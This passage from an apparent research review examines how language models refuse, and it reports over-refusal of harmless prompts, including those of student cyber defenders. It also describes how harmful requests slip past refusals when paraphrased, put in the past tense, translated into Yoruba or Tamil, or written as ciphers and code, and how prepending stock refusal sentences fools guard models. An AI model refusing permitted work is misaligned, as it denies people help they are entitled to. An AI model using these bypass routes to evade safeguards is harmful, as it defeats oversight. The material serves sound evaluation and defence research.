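Refusal rates vary even when the request stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs, with each model always choosing its most probable next token, only 12 to 58 percent of answers were identical. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change one token and then everything after it. But only 1 to 4.3 percent of verdicts flipped, and the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

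Simulating four identical models that each answer the same 100 requests shows how much their refusal rates would differ by chance. For encoded harmful requests, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by 0.04. The real models differed by 0.08, only just more than chance would produce. For encoded harmless requests, the real models differed by 0.69, compared with about 0.08 by chance.

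The amount of noise depends on the set-up, so each study has to measure its own. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings each. Between 5 and 13 percent of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording got an unsafe answer in another. To see whether repetition alone could explain this, they sent the original wording five times to two of the models at the least random setting, and no safe verdict became unsafe. By contrast, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that verdicts flipped for 7.8 percent of prompts at the same setting and 19.4 percent at a more random one, and recommends at least ten samples per prompt. With that much noise, a single answer to each wording would not be enough to detect a difference of 5 percent.

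### Judges that read words

When there are thousands of answers, another model usually classifies each one as a refusal or not. If that model relies on wording, the measurement will have the same fault that the test is meant to find.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this fault in guard models, classifiers that label requests and answers as harmful or harmless. WildGuardMix, a common training set for guards, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless". A guard could fit these examples by learning to look for either harmful content or an apology.

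To see which rule guards use, Feng and colleagues inserted a stock refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. When the sentence came first, the guard trained on WildGuardMix changed its verdict on 37.7 percent of harmful answers, compared with only 0.7 percent for three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France. Two guards trained on a similar dataset changed their verdicts on 21.7 and 16.0 percent. Two others, whose training data included many kinds of safe answer besides refusals, did so on about 5 percent, hardly more than with the control sentences. The guards differ in other ways too, so this comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the training data is responsible.

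The fault seems repairable. In seven of the guards, Feng and colleagues switched off the 0.7 to 8.6 percent of internal components most involved in these errors. The average flip rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with almost no loss in the guards' accuracy on ordinary answers.

General-purpose models make similar mistakes when they act as judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed a token refusal before harmful answers, and GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9 percent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Shorter instructions to ignore tone and grade only the content cut this to 1.7 percent. Some other judges changed few verdicts under the original instructions, so testers can find a reliable judge if they check.

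Like a model, a judge also needs to be tested on harmless material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that the guard PolyGuard caught most of the harmful answers to three kinds of role-play request but also marked at least 98 percent of the safe answers as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues' own judge also calls for caution because its definition of refusal is broad. When two other models relabelled a sample of its verdicts, they classed roughly half or more of the "refusals" as repetition or irrelevant answers. Excluding responses that repeated the request hardly changed Llama's gap with lookalike letters, but irrelevant answers were not excluded. Llama's score of 0.99 on harmless encoded requests is therefore better read as the rate at which it failed to help than as the rate at which it explicitly refused.

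On commercial services, a provider's separate filter may block a request before the model answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) recorded such blocks separately when screening models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A tester who does not do this may attribute the filter's decision to the model.

### What a finite set of prompts can establish

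Even a well-built test covers only some requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how high a model's failure rate could plausibly be when red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, finds no failures. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest plausible failure rate, roughly 3/n. This is 3 percent for 100 requests and 0.57 percent for 520, the size of one popular test set.

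The 520-request test is useful for detecting common failures but often misses rare ones. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass it 59 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent would take 2,995 requests, or 29,956 if the model fails once in ten thousand.

Testing a reworded request adds less evidence than testing a new one, because a model that refuses a request in one form is likely to refuse it in others. If a tester writes 100 requests in five forms each, the 500 results are therefore not independent. The standard correction divides the total number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forms per request and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 results provide about as much evidence as 167 independent ones.

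Kaur also explains why an attack's success rate is a poor measure of its value as a test. Suppose an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, since 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9. If the attack instead worked on 90 percent of both kinds, its failure would leave the odds unchanged. The success rate on unsafe models is therefore uninformative without the rate on safe ones, just as the refusal rate on harmful requests is uninformative without the rate on harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things.

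Testing more prompts of the same kind doesn't show how a model handles forms that nobody tested. A model that passes every test in English, French and Python could still fail often in LaTeX, unless there is some reason to think that it treats them alike. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results on kinds of attack held back from development. For refusal, these would be forms that the developers did not train on.

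One reproducible case in which a model refuses a task in plain English and carries it out in another form disproves the claim that its refusals always follow the task, but no number of matching results can prove it. A test can support a narrower claim, such as that the harm gap in a given form is within a certain distance of the plain-text gap. For Qwen with lookalike letters, Zhang and colleagues estimate the difference between the two gaps at 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.33. Narrowing the margin of error from 0.13 to 0.05 would take about seven times as many requests of each kind.

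## Harmless requests refused for their wording

Explaining how to blow up a balloon is harmless, so a model that refuses must be reacting to something other than the task, such as a word, a phrase or the general subject. Over-refusal is therefore direct evidence of what triggers refusal, although in less obvious cases the model may have understood the task and misjudged it. To distinguish these causes, researchers change one part of a harmless request, or one part of the training data, and see whether the refusal disappears.

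### XSTest and OR-Bench

Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote the questions in XSTest by hand. Its 250 harmless questions use words that also appear in harmful ones. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench is much larger. The paper describes 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly reject, with a smaller "hard" set that remains difficult for strong models. It also includes toxic prompts, so that a model can't look good by answering everything.

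In August 2026, Jordan tested six commercial models on XSTest, OR-Bench's hard set, and FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting only answers that two judge models both classified as refusals.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench (hard) | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
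| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

On XSTest, 0.4 percent is a single question, so the test can barely rank these models any more. The models may have learned to distinguish the senses of "kill", or their developers may have trained them on questions similar to those in XSTest, which has been public since 2023. The models still make many errors on the other two sets.

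The table leaves out requests that a provider's filter stopped. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. A user would therefore see about 24 percent of these prompts fail.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how older over-refusal tests and a newly generated one rank models. OR-Bench agreed fairly well with the new test (a rank correlation of 0.78), while XSTest had a weak negative correlation with it. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models, for instance, scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of the harmless prompts. Some over-refusal therefore reflects a general readiness to refuse rather than a reaction to any particular word. Refusal rates also varied by subject, with models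 refusing 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3 percent of those about illegal activities.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals along with direct ones. In Jordan's study, the judges found that GPT-5 mini refused 20.9 percent of all the prompts. Counting responses that open with a stock refusal phrase would have given 32.8 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway.

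### Swapping one word

The simplest way to test whether wording causes refusals is to change one word and keep the task the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used a direction in activation space to choose one word in each of a set of hard OR-Bench prompts, then replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Each model answered the same rewritten prompts, ten times per prompt.

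After the swap, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, on prompts that the model had originally refused. When the researchers replaced an unimportant word instead, refusals changed by at most 2 points, which could be chance. The task stayed the same, so these models fail the consistency condition. Most of the refusals remained after the swap, and they may have depended on other words in the prompt or on what the prompt asked for.

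A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers added an unrelated, alarming word to the end of 20 harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. Averaged over ten such words, refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it may have misunderstood the task rather than reacted to the vocabulary alone.

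### Same requests, different replies

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim find that this sensitivity to words comes partly from the way refusals begin. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the structure of the replies to the harmful requests. A typical reply in safety data opens with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim removed, moved or reworded these parts.

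The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of plainly harmful requests.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | XSTest (harmless) | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stock refusal only | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
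| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reason only | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reason naming the requested act | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39 to 71 percent, and naming the act in the reason raised it to 80 percent. The model still answered at most 6 percent of the harmful requests. With the stock refusal, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, but with the reason alone it gave instructions.

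Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered XSTest scores by 11 to 27 points across four models, even though the sentence doesn't express a refusal. One explanation is that a fixed opening gives the model a single behaviour that any cue common in harmful requests can trigger. The model has to use the content of the request to give a reason that names the act.

Kim and Kim also blanked out one token of a question at a time and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about its first word. After training with stock refusals and reasons, the most influential part was a risky-looking word in 48 of 79 XSTest questions and an informative part of the question in only 7. After training on reasons alone, the most influential part was informative in 78 of the 79. They sorted the parts by hand, so the exact counts depend on their judgement, but the difference is very large.

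Reply length doesn't explain the result, because one-sentence reasons about as long as the stock refusals kept most of the benefit. The pattern also held for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose XSTest score rose from 0.50 to 0.75 without the stock refusal.

The low rates of harmful answers apply only to plain requests. On four harder test sets, some of which include disguised requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 20 percent of requests on average after training on reasons alone and 21 percent after training on reasons plus the stock refusal. Dropping the stock refusal did no visible harm on these sets, but neither model was very safe. Kim and Kim did not use these sets to test the version that names the act.

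### Attaching refusals to one word

These comparisons show that the form of the reply matters, but they don't show that a model connects refusal to particular words. To test that, Kim and Kim chose five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, they made a version of the training data in which only replies to requests containing that word began with a stock refusal. About 51 of the 256 replies began this way. The other replies to harmful requests gave only a reason. They then tested each model on 50 harmless questions for each word.

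In ordinary safety data, requests containing "shoot" differ from other requests in many ways, any of which could make a model cautious about the word. The five versions of the data used here contain the same requests and reasons, and differ only in where the stock refusals appear. If the model trained with refusals attached to "shoot" refuses more "shoot" questions than the other four models, the placement of the refusals caused the difference.

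The Llama model with refusals on "shoot" answered 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, while the other four answered 88 to 90 percent. For "money" questions, stock refusals lowered compliance whichever word they were attached to. Compliance was 60 percent with reasons alone, 42 percent in the four versions with refusals on other words, and 36 percent with refusals on "money", so only 6 of the 24 points lost are specific to "money".

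Comparing each model with the other four versions removes this general effect. In all 20 combinations of the four model families and five words, the model complied less often on its targeted word than the other versions did on average. The average difference ranged from 8 to 15 points across families. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own because there were only 50 questions per word, but chance is unlikely to explain all 20 results. The experiment doesn't fully separate a word from its subject, because a harmless question about drugs shares both with a harmful one. "Shoot" is a better test because it can also be used about a different subject, as in shooting a photo or a goal.

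### Refusal triggers

A request can also resemble a harmful one without containing any alarming word. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for what remains of harmful requests once the harm is removed. To extract a trigger, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a training request, then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. They checked whether GPT-4o would answer the result and tried again if it would not. In one case, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became a request about retrieving them legally and securely.

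Xue and colleagues next rewrote each trigger in three versions, each allowed to differ more from the original. The first used different words but kept all the people, objects and actions. The second could drop one of these elements, and the third could drop several. They tested the rewritten triggers on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, before and after new safety training in which refusal examples had a weight α of 0.2.

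| Request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rewording a trigger made almost no difference to refusals, but removing parts of its content did, which counts against the idea that refusal follows exact words. The model seems to have learned to refuse a range of related subjects and situations, such as getting documents out of an office, whichever words describe them. Refusal still doesn't follow the task, because every request in the table is harmless.

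Xue and colleagues looked for the same closeness between refused requests and triggers in the activations of a second model, Llama 2. They gave it ordinary user requests from a collection called Koala and recorded the activation at each request's last token. They then measured its cosine similarity to each trigger's activation, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction, and averaged this over the layers from the fifteenth onward. For each request, they kept the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered ones. This shows only a correlation, since the researchers did not change the activations. Two requests can also be close because they share either words or a subject.

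The repair uses the triggers as harmless training data. Developers usually balance refusal examples with general instructions, and Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 of these, from a dataset called Alpaca, with only 248 harmless requests based on triggers. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: OR-Bench (hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
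| Refused: JailbreakBench, harmless | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Not refused: JailbreakBench, harmful | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Not refused: SORRY-Bench, harmful | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With Alpaca, the model refused nearly everything, including school mathematics. The matched requests almost eliminated the refusals in mathematics and roughly halved them on harmless JailbreakBench prompts. The model let more harmful requests through, but it got better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Its harm gap on JailbreakBench rose from 0.04 with Alpaca to 0.41 with matched requests. It still refused many more harmless requests than before safety training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miscount them.

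Harmless examples have to match the harmful ones closely. When the researchers trained on triggers with one element dropped, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21 to 55 percent, and they reached 60 percent when several were dropped. For unusual formats, developers can likewise train on harmless requests in the same format as the harmful ones.

### Cyber defenders

People who defend computer networks have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent.

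The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing any of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. The two groups contain different prompts, written by students with different problems, although Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. Students who used the terms may have been asking for more sensitive things, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rewording a request.

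The study includes one before-and-after test of claims of permission. The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorization, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of other prompts. When the researchers removed these mentions but kept the technical request, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7 percent. Permission should count in a request's favour, but the models refused these prompts more often. Some suspicion may be reasonable, since a model can't check such claims and attackers make them too. Some of the fall could also be chance, because the researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused and report no control in which they sent those prompts again unchanged.

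As with the refusal triggers, word lists explain only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or authorization claims scored 0.57. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, scored 0.83. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. The refusal rates they report are probably too high, because their phrase-matching method counted 50 percent of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, while human annotators counted 35 percent.

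### Changing what the answer hands over

Jordan found that changing the task while keeping the subject made a large difference to whether models refused, which suggests that they don't refuse because of subject alone. The study is mainly about whether a model grants a small request more readily after refusing a larger one, but it includes an experiment on what requests ask for. Jordan had other models label whether a full answer to each refused prompt would provide something usable, such as a procedure, script or template, or only an explanation or opinion. Where the labels agreed, 92 percent of the refused prompts asked for something usable.

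Jordan then took harmless and controversial prompts that a model refused on some tries and answered on others. In 265 cases where the prompt asked for something usable, a rewritten version asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. For example, "write a complaint letter" would become "explain how complaint letters work". Each model received its rewritten prompts four times and never refused in 263 of the 265 cases, or 257 if answers the judges disagreed on count as failures. Because the models had refused the original prompts only some of the time, about 29 cases would have had no refusals by chance if the rewriting had no effect.

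This is strong evidence that refusal in these 2026 models depends on more than whether the subject is alarming. The rewritten prompts kept the topic, and the refusals disappeared when the task changed. But the experiment covered only borderline prompts. Between 2 and 15 percent of each model's refused prompts were inconsistent enough to qualify, and none came from the harmful sets. The rewriting also changed the wording, since a request for an explanation is worded differently from a request for a script. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a control in which the wording changes but the answer would still provide the same thing.

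The one-word swaps by Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita come close to that control, though they used smaller models and different prompts. The swaps lowered refusal by at most 28 points, while Jordan's rewriting removed nearly all of it. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that both wording and task affect refusal and that the task matters more for borderline requests. A model can respond to the task and still be too cautious. People had labelled many of Jordan's original prompts harmless, but the models sometimes refused them.

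Newer systems can still refuse requests because of details irrelevant to the task. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the version about the model's own autonomy, 89 percent of calls to Claude Opus 5.5 ended in a refusal when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the certain option came first, although the choice was the same. The earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the calls. The Opus 5.5 refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so the fault may lie in the filter rather than in the model's refusal training.

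## The same request in another language, notation or code

Models also make the opposite error and answer a harmful request because of the form it comes in. Some reformulations test for this better than others. A request reworded in ordinary English is rarely hard for a model to process, but the rewording can easily change the task. Translation mostly preserves the task, though a model may process the other language poorly.

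### Rewordings in ordinary English

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, measured how well models still refuse harmful requests after ordinary paraphrasing. They had a language model write 1,000 paraphrases of each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Six models responded to the paraphrases at their least random setting, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was unsafe.

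| Model | Original requests answered unsafely | Paraphrases answered unsafely | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 1,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 1.5% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 2.5% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 26.4% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 18.2% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 35.7% | 91% |

The last column looks much worse than the one before it because 1,000 attempts give a rare failure many chances to occur. GPT-4o's failures were also unevenly spread across the 100 requests. It gave no unsafe answer to any paraphrase of 33 requests, but failed on 100 or more paraphrases of 6 others. If every paraphrase had carried the same 2.2 percent risk, it would almost certainly have failed at least once on every request. Errors by the judge also matter at rates this low. If the judge wrongly marked 1 percent of safe answers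 as unsafe, those errors would account for nearly half of GPT-4o's recorded failures.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B refused less often than the three models in the top rows, but on average they answered paraphrases about as often as the originals. The other three models refused every original but not every paraphrase. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these models' developers trained them on the JailbreakBench requests, which are public. If so, the score of 0 percent on the originals partly reflects familiar wording, and the 2 percent on paraphrases is a better estimate of how often the models fail on such tasks.

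A second set of rewordings, which also included details that an answer might contain, produced more failures. GPT-4o answered 3.6 percent of them unsafely, and 89 percent of the original requests had at least one rewording that it answered unsafely. However, added detail can change the task. "How do I whistle?" and "Where do I put my fingers to whistle loudly?" have related answers, but the second asks for something narrower. The plain paraphrases are therefore a fairer test of consistency. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk about the work, Addepalli (2025) concluded that safety training generalizes "partly, but not completely", which fits the results from both sets.

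Changing the tense had a larger effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that leading models of the time were much more likely to answer harmful requests when they were put in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of past-tense requests, and gave it 20 past-tense attempts at each harmful request. Before this training, 74 percent of the requests got at least one unsafe answer. The figure fell to 24 percent when refusals made up 2 percent of the training mix, and to 0 when they made up 5 percent. Refusals of harmless JailbreakBench requests rose from 3 percent before training to 6 percent with the first mix and 22 percent with the second. Without a test on harmless past-tense questions, it is unclear whether the model recognised the harmful tasks or became more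 likely to refuse anything in the past tense.

### Translation

A translated request is easier to match to its original, because a translator aims to keep the meaning fixed. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal test on this idea by pairing requests that differ in form but have the same meaning and are equally harmful. A model passes for two forms if, whenever it responds safely to one request in a pair, it also responds safely to the other. The test measures consistency but not selectivity, so a model that refuses every request would pass.

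Broomfield and colleagues translated harmful requests into Welsh and Tamil, which are rare in the web text used for pretraining. English makes up about 43 percent of one large web collection, Tamil 0.047 percent and Welsh 0.012 percent. The table shows how often six models gave harmful help.

| Model | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
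| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The Welsh and Tamil figures have standard errors of up to 6 percentage points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku clearly refused less reliably in Tamil than in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini models look safe in all three languages, but the scoring counts a failure to understand the request as a safe response. The six models understood only 45 percent of the Welsh and Tamil text requests. On average, their rate of harmful help rose from about 4 percent in English to about 9 percent in Welsh and Tamil. If all the harmful help in those two languages came from requests the models understood, the rate among those requests would be about 19 percent. The harmless requests were all in image form, so the harm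 gap can't be calculated for Welsh or Tamil.

Comparing results request by request also reveals inconsistencies that averages hide. When Broomfield and colleagues sent the same text as one message or split it over several, the average rates of harmful help were similar, at 21.0 and 24.1 percent. But half of the requests that got harmful help from Claude 3 Opus got it in only one format. Some of these mismatches would occur by chance.

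Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a broader set of languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated 572 harmful requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and sent them to three small open models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not refuse, for 8 of the 14 languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Arabic | Thai | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
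|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Refusal carried over almost completely to Spanish and German, less well to Korean, and poorly to Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Models also differed widely. Gemma refused more reliably in Korean than Qwen did in English, so small models need not have a gap as large as Llama's. The Yoruba figures may exaggerate the danger, because a model that misreads a request and answers something else counts as not refusing.

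### Notation, code and shared meaning

Refusal has also failed when harmful requests were written in forms other than human languages. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that putting harmful requests in cipher could keep the models of the time from refusing them. In 2024, other researchers reported that models refused less often when harmful requests were written as mathematical problems, and further work that year found a similar weakness with program code.

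These failures raise the question of whether a model represents a request the same way whatever its form. If it converted English, Korean and Python into one internal representation of meaning, refusal could depend on that representation and would then carry over to every form the model understands. Developers would have to teach refusal again for each form if the model handled them separately.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, argue that models do have such a shared representation. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, according to which one region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. Their basic test is an inequality:

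sim(A, B) > sim(A, C)

A and B are a model's activations for two inputs with the same meaning in different forms, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation. C is the activation for an unrelated input in the same form as B, and sim is cosine similarity. The test covered four models from 2022 to 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the activations for a sentence and its translation were closer to each other than to those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations in the middle layers were nearest to the English word for what came next, and only in the last layers were they nearest to the Chinese word. A model trained mainly on Chinese showed the reverse pattern with English text.

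Arithmetic gave a similar result. "5+3" and "five plus three" have similar activations, which is expected because the model already represents "5" and "five" similarly before doing any computation. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which shares no numbers with it, than to expressions with a different value, so the activations reflect something about the result as well as the symbols.

Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical expressions that record who sold what to whom. To check that shared words did not explain the similarity, they swapped the two names in the expression, which keeps the words but reverses the roles. The sentence was still closer to the correct expression than to the swapped one. BLOOM, the weakest of the models, did little better than chance on this test.

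The evidence for code is weaker. At commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers were closer to the English word "and" than to the token that came next. This links Python punctuation to an English word, but it doesn't show that the model represents what a program does, which it would need to do to refuse harmful code because of its task. Wu and colleagues also compared whole functions with their English descriptions, and found that the two often matched too loosely to produce similar activations.

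### Changing the shared representation

To check that the models use these shared activations, Wu and colleagues changed them. They took the difference between activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama 3's activations while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the tone of the text about as well as a difference taken from Spanish or Chinese words did.

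In the arithmetic test, the researchers gave a model sums such as "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". They shifted its activation at the plus sign from the English "three" towards "two". At the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to keep the total correct in more than 90 percent of 846 sums. A shift between English number words had therefore changed a calculation written in digits.

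A similar experiment used Python's `range` function, which counts from 0 if it receives only an end point, so `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` give the same numbers. Shifting Llama 2's activations towards the English word "start" and away from "end" made it write the longer version in up to 67 percent of 159 cases.

These models clearly use some meaning that is independent of form, at least for translated sentences and short sums, and refusal training could attach to that meaning. But it is a low standard to require only that two versions of a request be closer to each other than to an unrelated sentence. Two requests can meet it and still differ in whatever feature the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

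### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues found a refusal direction for each language, then removed the English one while models answered requests in other languages. Refusal dropped sharply in every language, and Gemma's rate of answering harmful Yoruba requests rose from 57 to 87 percent. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked just as well, making three models answer around 90 percent or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language.

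Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Gemma answered none of the harmful requests in most languages, though it still answered 28 percent in Yoruba. The directions were also close to parallel across languages. The models therefore don't have separate refusal mechanisms for English and German.

If the mechanism is shared, it is puzzling that Llama refuses 98 percent of harmful requests in English but only 71 percent in Korean. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 along the refusal direction:

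| | Harmless requests score | Harmful requests score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 | refuses all harmful requests |
| Korean | 2 to 4 | 4 to 7 | answers some harmful requests |
| Either language, direction removed | 0 | 0 | answers everything |
| Either language, 6 added to each score | above 5 | above 5 | refuses everything |

Harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in both languages, so the direction is the same, but in Korean some harmful requests fall below the threshold. Removing or adding the direction overrides these differences, which is why it works in both languages. Adding the direction is not a fix by itself, because it also makes the model refuse harmless requests, as the last row shows.

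To measure the separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from other requests of its own kind, harmful or harmless, and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the two groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. These are the averages for five languages, at the layer from which the researchers took the refusal direction:

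| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. Gemma's scores vary least, and its refusals also carried over best to German, Thai and Chinese. But the score doesn't predict how often a model refuses in a particular language. Llama has its lowest score in German, where it refused almost as reliably as in English, and its second-highest in Yoruba, where it answered 83 percent of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is raised because the harmful requests form a tight group, even though that group is poorly separated from the harmless requests.

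Better support comes from the harmful requests that the models answered, which lay between the harmful and harmless groups. Wang and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between these requests and the ones that the models refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations of the answered requests made the models refuse nearly all of them. Adding it to those of the refused requests made the models answer 20 to 70 percent of them. A request's position in this space therefore affects whether a model refuses it. It remains unclear whether the model fails to detect the harm in some languages or detects it without refusing.

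### Rewriting requests in plain English

If a model refuses most reliably in plain English, a system can put each request into plain English before deciding. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this in three steps:

1. A model restates the request in plain English without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the restated request.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the main model answers the original request.

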